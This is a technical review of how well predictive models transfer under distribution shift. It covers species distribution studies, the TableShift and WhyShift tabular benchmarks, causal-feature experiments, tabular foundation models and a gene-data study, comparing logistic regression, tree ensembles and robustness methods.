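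The northern sites are spread evenly from 0 to 10 degrees and the southern sites from 10 to 20. With plenty of northern training data, three models give these results:

| Model | AUC in the north | AUC in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on temperature | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Decision tree | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression on temperature and its square | 0.85 | 0.85 |

In the north, warmer sites are always better for the species. The simple logistic regression extends this trend and ranks the southern sites in reverse order of suitability. The decision tree's predictions level off beyond its training range, so it gives all southern sites the same score. Both models predict that the species grows at every southern site. Charney and colleagues found similar over-prediction with almost every algorithm, even for species with narrow ranges.

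The regression with a squared term learns the whole curve from its northern half because it assumes the correct shape. All three models are equally accurate on the source, but the two regressions are the best and the worst on the target. How well a regression transfers can therefore depend more on whether its assumed shape is right than on how simple it is.

### Comparisons with little or no reversal

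In *A comprehensive evaluation of predictive performance of 33 species distribution models*, Norberg, Abrego and colleagues (2019) found that extrapolation was much harder than interpolation, but models that did well at one generally did well at the other. They compared 33 versions of 15 methods on five datasets: Nordic birds, British butterflies, Australian herbs, trees in the eastern United States and vegetation in northern Norway. To test interpolation, they split the sites at random. For the hardest extrapolation test, they ordered the sites along the main axis of environmental variation, trained on one half and tested on the other.

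Most of the best models were kinds of GLM. This agrees with the trout study's finding that regressions can transfer well, but not with its finding that flexible models perform best on randomly held-out sites. The difference may be due to the data, since each training set had only 150 or 600 sites and included many rare species. Norberg and colleagues expect flexible models to do better with plenty of data on a few common species.

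Their results also suggest that regularisation can help when the data include rare species. On such data, a GLM that shrank its weights towards zero usually beat a similar one that did not, although one penalised version did poorly. In three pairs of models that differed only in whether they included interactions between environmental features, the version without interactions did better overall. A version of MARS was among the five best methods, even though MARS had transferred poorly in Finland.

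One pair of models changed order in the hardest extrapolation test. The best model overall fitted all species jointly and used each site's location as well as its environment, but the same model without location did somewhat better in this test. Location helps to predict sites near the training data but is of little use far away.

Valavi, Elith and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible species distribution modelling methods perform well on spatially separated testing data*, reached a conclusion that conflicts more directly with the trout study. Other comparisons are too close to favour either side. *Climate-Driven Range Dynamics of the High-Altitude Frog Nanorana parkeri in Xizang, China* gives these AUCs for three models of one species:

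| Model | Ordinary cross-validation | Spatial blocks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.750 | 0.672 | 0.078 |
| Regularised GLM | 0.734 | 0.691 | 0.043 |
| Boosted trees | 0.692 | 0.584 | 0.108 |

The random forest and the GLM switched ranks, but their scores on the spatial blocks differed by only 0.019, and each of those scores varied by about 0.07. The boosted trees' score fell the most, and they were also the least accurate model under ordinary cross-validation.

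Yates and colleagues, a group of 50 experts, found no consistent pattern across tests of transfer. They noted that simple models often transfer better but can also mislead in new conditions. They found that success depended much more on how similar the two environments were than on the distance between them.

Qiao, Feng and colleagues (2019) examined environmental similarity in *An evaluation of transferability of ecological niche models*, using 16 invented species whose suitable climates they knew exactly. They trained 11 algorithms on one or more of six regions of Eurasia and tested them on the rest. Scores fell as the test climates became less similar to the training climates, and no algorithm accurately recovered a species' suitable climates from a single region. They recommend measuring how similar the training and target climates are before transferring a model. For the western trees,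 too, climatic distance affected performance more than the choice of algorithm did.

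## TableShift: fifteen prediction tasks with a built-in shift

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compares 19 methods on 15 tasks from health, finance, education and public policy. Most other tests of transfer cover one field, such as medicine or ecology, and compare models on only a few datasets. Each TableShift task has a yes-or-no outcome and a fixed split between a source and a target domain.

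The researchers tested three boosted-tree libraries (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), a plain neural network, five neural networks designed for tables, and ten methods meant to make predictions robust to shift. For each method and task, they tried 100 settings and kept the one with the best accuracy on source validation data. They then measured its accuracy on separate source and target test sets. The table gives the shift gap, in percentage points, for the better of XGBoost and LightGBM on seven of the tasks.

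| Task | What differs in the target | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|
| Next answer correct in an online tutor (ASSISTments) | School | 34.5 |
| Repayment of a home-equity loan (HELOC) | Estimated credit risk | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance coverage | Disability status | 14.5 |
| Low degree completion at a college | Type of institution | 11.2 |
| Hospital readmission within 30 days | Source of admission | 5.9 |
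| Diabetes diagnosis | Race | 4.5 |
| Income of at least $56,000 | Region | 1.25 |

These gaps are probably larger than typical shifts would produce. Gardner and colleagues included a task only if tuned boosted trees showed a statistically significant gap on it. Where several splits were plausible, they chose the one that gave these trees the largest gap. Any comparison of gaps on TableShift is therefore somewhat biased against XGBoost and LightGBM.

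### Pooled and within-task correlation

Across all tasks and methods, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.81. Gardner and colleagues conclude that improving a model's source accuracy is likely to improve its target accuracy. The pooled correlation is weak evidence for this, because it mixes differences between models with differences between tasks. Some tasks are easy in both domains and others are hard in both, which produces a trend even if the choice of model makes no difference.

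Suppose that three models have these source and target accuracies on three tasks:

| Task | Linear model | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 63 → 61 | 65 → 58 | 67 → 61 |
| Medium | 78 → 76 | 80 → 73 | 82 → 76 |
| Easy | 93 → 91 | 95 → 88 | 97 → 91 |

The correlation over all nine points is 0.98, but within each task it is exactly zero. The pooled correlation can stay high even if the models' ranking reverses from source to target in every task. If the target accuracies were 62, 60 and 58 on the hard task, with the same pattern on the other two, it would still be 0.97.

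Benchmarks in other fields have the same problem. *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility* (2026) reports a score whose correlation with the outcome of interest was 0.68 across the averages of seven benchmark families, but only 0.24 within families.

Across the 15 TableShift tasks, the results for XGBoost alone have a correlation of 0.76, so most of the pooled trend could come from differences between tasks rather than between models. The published accuracies also allow a direct check within each task. The next table does this for the nine methods with no robustness component. The last column leaves out one of them, TabTransformer, because it was much less accurate than the rest on several tasks.

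| Task | Correlation, nine methods | Correlation without TabTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| College completion | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Hypertension | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Hospital readmission | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Food stamps | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Public health insurance | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Income | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| ASSISTments | 0.41 | −0.01 |
| HELOC | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Voting | −0.18 | −0.05 |

(On four of the other six tasks, the nine methods had almost the same source accuracy. On the remaining two, which use intensive-care records, two of the methods were impractical to train.)

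Source accuracy predicted target accuracy well on some tasks and not at all on others, but no task showed a clear negative trend. Small test sets may explain some of the weak correlations. HELOC has only 278 source test cases, so each source accuracy has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and this noise could hide a real trend.

A high correlation can also depend on a few poor models. On hypertension and readmission, much of the correlation came from TabTransformer. An analyst would rule out such a model and need to choose among the best few. On HELOC, XGBoost scored higher than CatBoost on the source (74.5% versus 72.7%) but lower on the target (43.1% versus 58.2%).

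Gardner and colleagues also averaged each method's accuracy over many tasks, which largely removes the effect of task difficulty. The source and target averages had a correlation of 0.96 on the ten tasks with several training domains and 0.83 on the other five. Methods that are more accurate on average at the source therefore tend to be more accurate on average at the target, though this is less useful to an analyst with a single task. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022) found that for image classifiers, too, the relation between source and target accuracy depends largely on the dataset.

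### How much of the gap comes from the base rate

The shift gap in TableShift was larger on tasks with more label shift, with a correlation of about 0.7. Gardner and colleagues measured label shift as the squared difference between the shares of positive cases in the two domains. They found no clear relation between the gap and their measures of covariate or concept shift.

Part of the link with label shift is arithmetic. In HELOC, 25.5% of the source test cases and 56.9% of the target ones are positive, so a rule that always predicts a negative outcome is 74.5% accurate on the source and 43.1% on the target. XGBoost gets exactly these scores, as do seven of the other 11 methods tested on HELOC. XGBoost's scores also match those of a constant prediction on the childhood lead and sepsis tasks, where positive cases are rare. Its gaps on these three tasks reflect only the change in the base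 rate and don't show whether the patterns it learned would transfer.

In ASSISTments, the share of correct answers fell from 69.5% to 43.7%, so always predicting a correct answer would lose 25.8 percentage points of accuracy. LightGBM lost 34.5 points, so the change in base rate does not fully explain its drop.

Gardner and colleagues also report that source accuracy and label shift together explain 99% of the variance in target accuracy. This seems too high, because the same regression on XGBoost's 15 results explains about 76% of the variation around the average target accuracy. It reaches 99% only without an intercept and with variation measured from zero, which may be how the published figure was calculated. Almost any prediction of roughly the right size scores well by that measure.

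TableShift's evidence on concept shift is weak because its measure does not use target outcomes. The measure compares the internal values of a neural network, trained on source data, when it is given features from each domain. If the same features led to different outcomes in the target domain, these values would not change, so the measure cannot rule out concept shift as a cause of the gaps. It also has a correlation of 0.99 with TableShift's measure of covariate shift, which is unsurprising if both respond mainly to the features.

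### Robustness methods compared on the same tasks

No method in TableShift consistently beat the boosted-tree libraries. CatBoost did best overall, with target accuracy that averaged 99.4% of the best result any method achieved on each task. FT-Transformer, a neural network, was next with 96.8%, followed by XGBoost and LightGBM, both with 96.4%.

Some of the ten robustness methods train for the worst case among a set of populations. Group DRO, for example, gives more weight to whichever training group currently has the highest loss. Others, such as CORAL, train a neural network to represent all the training domains similarly. Gardner and colleagues report that such methods tended to have smaller gaps, but only because they had lower source accuracy, not higher target accuracy.

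Even the smaller gaps come largely from an uneven comparison. The domain-based methods were impractical to train on ASSISTments, which has more than 700 training schools, so their averages cover nine tasks. The averages for the boosted trees cover ten, including ASSISTments, which has the largest gap. The next table averages the published accuracies over the same nine tasks for every method, with gaps calculated before rounding.

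| Method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 85.3 | 81.8 | 3.5 |
| XGBoost | 84.9 | 80.5 | 4.5 |
| LightGBM | 84.7 | 80.3 | 4.4 |
| Plain neural network | 83.5 | 79.5 | 4.0 |
| Group DRO | 83.2 | 79.1 | 4.1 |
| CORAL | 82.4 | 77.7 | 4.7 |

With ASSISTments included, XGBoost's average gap was 7.4 points and Group DRO's was 4.1. On the same nine tasks, their average gaps differed by only 0.4 points. Of the methods that ran on all nine, CatBoost had the highest source and target accuracy and the smallest gap, so neither the largest-gap claim nor the reversal claim holds for these averages.

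### Logistic regression on six of the tasks

None of the 19 methods is a linear model, so TableShift's main results cannot show whether linear models transfer better than trees. *AdapTable* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) provides part of that comparison by testing logistic regression and three tree ensembles on six TableShift tasks. The table gives each model's balanced accuracy on the target, followed by its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two outcomes.

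| Task | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 63.5 / 44.2 | 58.2 / 32.2 | 57.6 / 39.9 | 65.4 / 51.7 |
| Voting | 80.2 / 76.2 | 81.7 / 68.4 | 80.5 / 75.8 | 80.4 / 76.8 |
| Hospital readmission | 61.4 / 58.9 | 64.4 / 42.1 | 63.1 / 61.3 | 63.4 / 61.8 |
| Intensive-care mortality | 61.6 / 62.2 | 85.2 / 52.0 | 79.9 / 64.3 | 81.4 / 59.8 |
| Childhood lead | 50.0 / 47.9 | 50.0 / 47.9 | 50.0 / 47.9 | 50.0 / 47.9 |
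| Diabetes | 71.0 / 55.4 | 76.5 / 46.9 | 71.5 / 56.2 | 65.0 / 59.3 |

At least one tree ensemble beat logistic regression on both balanced accuracy and macro F1 on every task except childhood lead, where all four models tied. Logistic regression beat XGBoost on HELOC by 5.9 points of balanced accuracy, but XGBoost's score had a standard error of 7.2 points. The random forest had the highest balanced accuracy on four tasks but the lowest macro F1 on all five tasks where the models differed, so the ranking depends heavily on the measure. These are only target scores, so they do not show which model had the largest gap or whether any ranking reversed.

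Kim and colleagues also tested a correction for label shift that estimates the target's outcome rates from unlabelled cases. For CatBoost, it raised macro F1 from 51.7 to 65.4 on HELOC and from 47.9 to 61.7 on childhood lead. The correction also recalibrates the probabilities, so label shift may not account for the whole gain. On voting, balanced accuracy fell from 80.4 to 79.6.

### Worst-group accuracy

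A model can also lose accuracy when the mix of people changes, even if every kind of person was in the training data. Suppose a model is 92% accurate for a group that makes up 90% of the source and 72% accurate for the remaining 10%. Its source accuracy is 90%, but its accuracy would fall to 72% in a target domain that contains only the smaller group. The lowest accuracy in any group, called worst-group accuracy, is therefore the lowest overall accuracy that such a change in the mix can produce.

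In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) compared 17 kinds of model on this measure, including four tree ensembles, ridge logistic regression, and methods designed for fairness or robustness. They tested more than 340,000 combinations of model and settings across eight datasets. They divided the people in each dataset into four groups by two attributes, usually race and sex.

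The researchers compared the most accurate version of each kind of model. On all eight datasets, the tree ensembles' worst-group accuracy was at least as good as that of every other kind, within the margin of error. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost was significantly better than the robustness methods on both overall and worst-group accuracy. These results are evidence against the idea that a linear model is safer for minority groups. However, some of the datasets have only 1,000 to 2,000 cases, so a real difference between models could fall within the margin of error.

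Gardner and colleagues calculated the correlation between overall and worst-group accuracy separately for each dataset and kind of model, which avoids TableShift's pooling problem. The median correlation was 0.87. But some correlation is inevitable, because overall accuracy includes the worst group. The groups were also in the training data, so this is an easier test than predicting for a new school or hospital.

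The criterion for choosing a model's settings affected the robustness methods more than the trees. One criterion is the lowest average loss on the hardest cases. XGBoost models chosen this way had nearly the same worst-group accuracy as those chosen for overall accuracy. Group DRO and a related method did significantly worse when chosen this way, although they are designed to protect against bad cases.

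### Causal features against all features

Another possible safeguard is to use only features that cause the outcome. Smoking can cause diabetes, and this should hold in any population. If a feature is only correlated with diabetes, such as having a particular insurance plan, the correlation may change between populations. If the training data include all the direct causes and their effects stay the same, a model based on them has the lowest worst-case error under arbitrary changes to the features.

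Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the question in their title, *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, on 16 tasks, 14 of them from TableShift. They used earlier research to classify each feature by its causal relation to the outcome. For diabetes, the clear causes included education and former smoking. A wider "arguably causal" set added features such as obesity and diet, which may also change after a diagnosis. They classified high blood pressure as anti-causal because diabetes raises the risk of it.

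Models trained on all the features had the highest source and target accuracy on all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. On seven tasks, the models trained only on clearly causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome. These models had a smaller gap between source and target accuracy than the models with all features on just one task, hospital mortality, because they predicted the more common outcome there. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones raised target accuracy on all five tasks that had them. The models included tree ensembles and neural networks but no linear models.

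Nastl and Hardt suggest an explanation. If two domains contain the same combinations of features and differ only by covariate shift, the most accurate rule for one is also the most accurate for the other. Boosted trees with plenty of data can get close to this rule, but only if they use all the features.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that this was not a fair test of causal theory. On three of the tasks, many of the features classified as causal had some of the largest concept shifts, while many of the others had almost none. The classification may be wrong, or the data may lack other causes that vary between places. They also simulated a case in which causal features do better, as a simplified version shows. Suppose

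outcome = causal feature + s × second feature + noise

where the features and the noise are independent and have a variance of 1. In the source, s = 1, so a linear regression on both features learns a weight of 1 for each. On a target with a different s, the squared errors are

both features: 1 + (1 − s)²

causal feature alone: 1 + s²

If the second feature keeps its full effect (s = 1), using both features gives an error of 1, compared with 2 for the causal feature alone. If the effect reverses (s = −1), using both gives an error of 5, and the causal feature alone still gives 2. The errors are equal at s = ½, so using both features is better as long as the second one keeps more than half its effect. This may be why models using all features did better in practice, since few of the features need to be perfectly stable.

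ASSISTments was the one exception. Models there had higher target accuracy without the feature for the skill a question tests, such as rounding, even though this skill almost certainly affects whether a student answers correctly. A causal feature can therefore be unstable too. For example, the effect of a skill may depend on what a school has already taught.

### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on huge numbers of tables. They take a labelled training table as context and predict outcomes for new rows without further training. One of them, TabFM, finished ahead of tuned tree ensembles on ordinary test sets. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine such models on three TableShift tasks: HELOC, voting and childhood lead.

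The models' AUCs were 0.003 to 0.060 lower on the target than on the source. The losses were smallest on voting, where most models had a source AUC of 0.88 to 0.90, and largest on childhood lead. On HELOC, TableShift's boosted trees lost 14.5 (CatBoost) to 31.4 (XGBoost) points of accuracy, but the foundation models lost only a moderate amount of AUC. AUC does not depend on the base rate, so this is consistent with the change in the base rate causing much of the loss of accuracy on HELOC.

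Loza and colleagues conclude that models with a higher source AUC tend to have a higher target AUC. HELOC is a partial exception, because the two versions of a model called TabICL had the highest target AUCs there despite middling source AUCs. However, the source AUCs ranged only from 0.70 to 0.74. With 278 source test cases, each has a standard error of nearly 0.04, about as large as the whole range, so they are weak evidence of which model is best.

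The researchers also compared models by their pretraining data. The average gap was 0.019 for models they classed as trained on real tables, 0.015 for a mixed group and 0.012 for those trained on synthetic tables. These differences are small and the grouping is doubtful, since the researchers classed TabFM as trained on real tables although the paper also describes its training data as synthetic. The study included no tree ensemble or linear model, so it does not show whether foundation models lose less accuracy than either.

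There is little reason to expect these models to be robust, because the labelled rows and the rows to predict normally come from the same population during pretraining. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the foundation model TabPFN that was pretrained on tables that change over time. On 14 datasets, including some derived from images, every shift that harmed the ordinary model also harmed this version, and results on three datasets got worse. They recommend monitoring for harmful shifts before relying on a model's predictions, and propose a way to do so without outcomes from the new population.

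## WhyShift: when the link between features and outcome changes

TableShift does not establish how much accuracy a model loses to concept shift. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) estimates this loss from outcomes in the target data. Its benchmark, WhyShift, has five datasets. Three come from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and are used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has moved house in the past year, or has public health insurance. The other two are used to predict whether a traffic accident causes a long delay and whether a taxi ride takes more than 30 minutes.

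WhyShift compares 22 methods in over 86,000 configurations. Six are standard methods: logistic regression with a ridge penalty, a support vector machine, a plain neural network and three tree ensembles (random forest, LightGBM and XGBoost). Five others train a neural network for the worst case among a set of populations, and the remaining 11 modify XGBoost by reweighting the training data or adding fairness constraints. Unless stated otherwise, each method uses the settings that gave it the highest accuracy on source validation data.

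### Splitting a loss of accuracy into two parts

Liu and colleagues used a method called DISDE to divide each loss between covariate shift and concept shift. It compares a source-trained model's errors on cases with similar features in the two domains. Let p(x) and q(x) be how common the features x are in the source and the target. The method defines a shared population in which the frequency of x is proportional to

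p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is large only for features that are common in both domains. The method then moves from the source error to the target error in three steps:

1. Change the mix of features from the source's to the shared one, keeping the source's error rate for each x.
2. Keep the shared mix, but switch to the target's error rate for each x.
3. Change the mix from the shared one to the target's, keeping the target's error rates.

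The change in error at the second step is the part due to concept shift. The first and third steps together give the part due to covariate shift. Suppose a model has these error rates for two groups of workers:

| Workers | Share of source | Share of target | Error in source | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 80% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Older | 20% | 80% | 20% | 40% |

The shared population is half younger and half older. The error rises from 12% on the source to 15% after the first step, 30% after the second and 36% on the target. Concept shift therefore accounts for 15 points of the 24-point increase, and covariate shift for the other 9.

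Cases whose features occur only in the target get no weight in the shared population, so the split attributes errors on them to covariate shift even if their outcomes also follow a different rule. The concept part can also grow simply because outcomes in the target are harder for any model to predict.

Liu and colleagues calculated relative regret to see whether a better model for the target exists. Relative regret is the source model's error on the target divided by the lowest target error that the same kind of model can achieve, minus 1. It was small on five common benchmarks where the source was the largest demographic group and the target the smallest, such as white men and non-white women. This may help explain why the tree ensembles' overall accuracy predicted their worst-group accuracy so well in earlier tests on similar data. Regret was much larger when an income model trained on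 data from California was applied to Puerto Rico.

Liu and colleagues give two figures for how often concept shift dominates, 80% in their introduction and 87.2% in the main text and appendix. The second is better supported because they define it exactly. Among pairs of domains where XGBoost lost more than 8 points of accuracy, concept shift accounted for over half the loss in 87.2% and over 60% of it in 70.2%. The main text gives the number of these pairs as 169, but in the appendix 169 is the total for all seven main settings, including pairs with small losses. No whole number of pairs out of 169 gives 87.2%, whereas 41 and 33 pairs out of 47 match the two percentages. Many of these pairs share a source state, so they are not independent evidence.

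Covariate shift sometimes accounted for more of the loss than concept shift. For accident models trained in Minnesota, it did so in 8 of the 11 pairs with losses above 5 points. It also did so in all four comparisons between years with losses of that size.

### Source accuracy as a guide within one task

The researchers chose one target for each of seven settings to study more closely. Six of the shifts are natural, and the researchers constructed the seventh by sampling mostly younger Californians for the source and mostly older ones for the target. The table gives XGBoost's accuracy loss in percentage points and the R² between source and target accuracy across all configurations of the 22 methods. R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy that a straight line through the results explains.

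| Task | Source → target | Loss | Share from concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |
| Public insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Taxi rides | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Public insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Moving house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
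| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |

Source accuracy predicted target accuracy well in the two settings where covariate shift dominated and less well in the other five, which supports the claim that it is a poor predictor under concept shift. Among those five, however, R² does not fall steadily as the share from concept shift rises. The taxi task has both the largest share and the highest R². Gardner and colleagues' correlation of 0.81 on TableShift corresponds to an R² of 0.66, higher than in any of these five settings, but it pools tasks of different difficulty.

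R² also has no sign, so it cannot show whether a better source score goes with a better or a worse target score. Across the best versions of the 22 methods, the correlation between published source and target accuracies is 0.88 for New York from 2010 to 2017, −0.03 for Puerto Rico and −0.51 for Hawaii. Methods that were more accurate in Mississippi, the source, therefore tended to be less accurate in Hawaii. Over half of the 22 methods are XGBoost or modifications of it, so these correlations rest on fewer than 22 independent comparisons.

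### Logistic regression against the tree ensembles

An appendix to the study gives the accuracies needed to compare model families directly. Each cell shows source accuracy, then target accuracy, in per cent.

| Source → target | Logistic regression | Random forest | LightGBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California → Puerto Rico | 80.5 → 73.2 | 81.1 → 72.9 | 81.2 → 71.4 | 81.4 → 71.7 |
| Mississippi → Hawaii | 76.9 → 76.9 | 80.2 → 72.0 | 79.5 → 71.3 | 80.0 → 71.2 |
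| New York City → Bogotá | 83.6 → 73.7 | 85.8 → 73.4 | 86.4 → 72.7 | 86.5 → 73.0 |
| California → Oregon | 82.3 → 67.7 | 86.2 → 66.5 | 86.6 → 65.4 | 86.6 → 65.4 |
| Nebraska → Louisiana | 83.2 → 66.3 | 85.5 → 68.3 | 85.7 → 70.0 | 85.8 → 70.1 |
| New York, 2010 → 2017 | 75.3 → 66.7 | 78.5 → 70.6 | 79.1 → 71.8 | 79.0 → 71.6 |
| Younger → older Californians | 92.4 → 81.5 | 92.2 → 81.2 | 93.0 → 82.4 | 92.6 → 81.6 |

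In the first four settings, logistic regression was the least accurate of the four models on the source and the most accurate on the target. Concept shift caused most of XGBoost's loss in all four, and also in the move from Nebraska to Louisiana. In that move, however, the tree ensembles kept their lead and the two boosted models extended it, so concept shift made a reversal possible but did not guarantee one.

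In two of the four reversals, Puerto Rico and Bogotá, logistic regression beat the random forest by only 0.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. It led by 1.2 points in Oregon and 4.9 in Hawaii.

The Hawaii result depends heavily on the base rate, since most people do not move house in a given year. One of the robust methods scored 78.6% there in every run, as a model would if it predicted that nobody had moved. Logistic regression scored lower, at 76.9%. The models' macro F1, which gives equal weight to movers and non-movers, is available only as an average over 50 target states. For models trained in Mississippi, it was 0.488 for logistic regression, 0.534 for the random forest, 0.586 for XGBoost and 0.590 for LightGBM. So logistic regression looks safest in Hawaii partly because it seldom predicts a move.

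Liu and colleagues conclude that tree ensembles were competitive on the target in six of the seven settings, meaning that they ranked among the top three of five classes of methods. In Hawaii and Bogotá they ranked third. The researchers also found that the ensembles' shift gaps were no smaller than those of other methods, and suggest that their good target accuracy may just reflect a better fit to the source. That explanation is consistent with the results in Louisiana and New York, where the ensembles led on both source and target. In the four reversals, XGBoost's gap exceeded logistic regression's by 2.4 to 8.8 points, enough to erase its lead on the source.

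The choice of target also matters. Liu and colleagues picked the seven pairs to represent a wide range of concept shifts, not to be typical source-target pairs. Their full benchmark has 22 settings, most with many targets each. At least one tree ensemble beat logistic regression on average across the targets in 21 of the 22 settings, by 0.6 to 12.7 points. The exception was taxi models trained in New York City. For accident models trained in California, XGBoost averaged 79.8% over 13 other states and logistic regression 70.1%, even though logistic regression did better in Oregon. An analyst who does not know where a model will be used would usually do better with a tree ensemble on these tasks.

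Newer kinds of model have not clearly outperformed tree ensembles under concept shift. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compared a tabular foundation model with XGBoost on nine datasets from WhyShift and TableShift. XGBoost was more accurate under both covariate and concept shift, and its lead was larger under concept shift.

### The missing feature in Puerto Rico

To find out what changed between California and Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues trained one model on each population, weighting the cases towards the shared mix of features. They then fitted a small decision tree to the difference between the two models' predictions. For XGBoost, the largest differences were among college graduates who worked roughly full-time in fields such as management, business, finance, law and education.

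These jobs often depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish. The income data did not include English proficiency, so WhyShift added it from the census survey. XGBoost's drop in accuracy then shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, and its target accuracy rose to 79.7%. Target accuracy improved for all 22 methods.

A change in the distribution of an unrecorded feature can look like concept shift, and adding that feature to the data can remove the apparent shift. Suppose that in both the source and the target, 60% of graduates who speak fluent English earn more than $50,000, compared with 20% of other graduates. If 90% of graduates are fluent in the source and 20% in the target, the share of graduates earning more than $50,000 is 56% in the source and 28% in the target.

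| Model for graduates | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without English proficiency | 56% | 28% |
| With English proficiency | 62% | 76% |

Adding the language feature changes the model's prediction from a high income for every graduate to a high income only for fluent graduates. This rule works in both places, so the concept shift has become a covariate shift. Liu and colleagues suggest that missing features like this make concept shift common in tables. It should be rarer in image recognition, where the picture usually contains what a person needs to label it. Neither a linear model nor a tree ensemble can make up for an unrecorded feature unless other features contain the same information. In the two-feature model, by contrast, the stable feature was available, but the models gave it too little weight.

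The size of the improvement in Puerto Rico is hard to interpret because only 10.6% of the people in the sample there earned more than $50,000, compared with 41.1% in California. A model that predicted an income of $50,000 or less for everyone in Puerto Rico would be 89.4% accurate, almost 10 points better than XGBoost with the new feature. Since people with weaker English tend to earn less in California, the feature may help mainly by lowering predicted incomes across the island. The accuracies do not distinguish this effect from an improved ability to identify who earns more.

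The same feature brought no significant improvement when the researchers moved the models from California to South Dakota, so missing features have to be found separately for each target. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) tried a more general remedy. It used language models to turn each row into numeric features, sometimes including information about where the row came from. This improved robustness in some cases but did not consistently beat tree ensembles.

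### What a few labelled target cases can do

Liu and colleagues also tested whether labelled cases from Puerto Rico could help directly. They trained five models, including logistic regression and all three tree ensembles, on 20,000 Californians, then added 250 people from Puerto Rico. Choosing these people from the group with the largest differences in predictions worked better than choosing them at random from the whole island. However, the comparison does not count the outcome data from Puerto Rico needed to find that group, and the researchers assumed they had 4,000 such cases in the case study. An analyst with that many could train on all of them.

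Target data can also guide the choice of settings. For the Puerto Rico task, three criteria that use only Californian data gave similar results: average accuracy, accuracy in the worst subgroup, and the smallest difference between subgroups. Choosing settings by accuracy on labelled data from Puerto Rico substantially improved the tree ensembles and the methods that train for the worst case, but did little for methods that reweight the training data. Part of the benefit may again come from the base rate, because this criterion favours versions that rarely predict a high income.

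*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the benchmark to eight datasets and 45 methods. In its current version, methods designed for robustness do no better than ordinary ones. The underlying model, such as LightGBM, and how the analyst chooses its settings matter more than how the method defines the worst case.

An analyst needs more labelled cases when the candidate models are closer in accuracy. Suppose two models give different predictions for 20% of target cases. With 400 labelled cases, the estimated difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 points. A sample of that size would probably reveal a difference as large as the 5.7 points between logistic regression and XGBoost in Hawaii. Detecting the 0.3 points between logistic regression and the random forest in Bogotá would take about 89,000 cases, but a difference that small hardly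 affects the choice.

### Ridge regression and tree ensembles on gene data

The census tasks have recorded outcomes, but in many scientific problems researchers cannot measure the outcome and train on a substitute instead. If the link between the features and that substitute changes, this is also concept shift. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) calls this supervision drift and tests whether ridge regression or tree ensembles perform better under it.

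Their data come from human cells carrying Cas13d, an enzyme used to reduce a gene's activity by cutting its RNA. Each case is one of about 252,000 RNA transcripts. The features are the transcript's abundance, on a logarithmic scale, and its rank within the sample. The researchers had no direct measure of how well the enzyme worked on each transcript, so they used the change in the transcript's abundance between day 2 and day 7 in the HEK293FT cell line as a substitute label, which they kept fixed in every test.

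They trained models on day 2 data and tested them on held-out transcripts from the same day. For the shift between cell lines, they trained on K562 and tested on HEK293FT. For the shift over time, they trained on HEK293FT at day 2 and tested on day 7. The table gives R², which is negative when a model does worse than always predicting the average, followed by the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for an unrelated one.

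| Test | Ridge regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cell line and day | 0.356 / 0.442 | 0.374 / 0.383 | 0.377 / 0.386 |
| Another cell line | 0.331 / 0.399 | 0.310 / 0.364 | 0.340 / 0.393 |
| Day 2 to day 7 | −0.145 / 0.008 | −0.322 / 0.139 | −0.155 / 0.056 |

All the models failed under the change over time, including the simpler one. Ridge regression had the least negative R² but ranked the transcripts almost at random, while the random forest had the worst R² but ranked them best. Between cell lines, ridge regression overtook the random forest on R², but XGBoost had the highest R² in both tests. The researchers did not tune the models or report margins of error, so the small differences could be due to chance.

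Ridge regression had little chance to show an advantage here because both features measure the same quantity. In HEK293FT, the Spearman correlation between abundance and the label was −0.468 at day 2 and −0.001 at day 7. Once abundance no longer predicted the label, there was no better feature for the ridge penalty to shift weight to.

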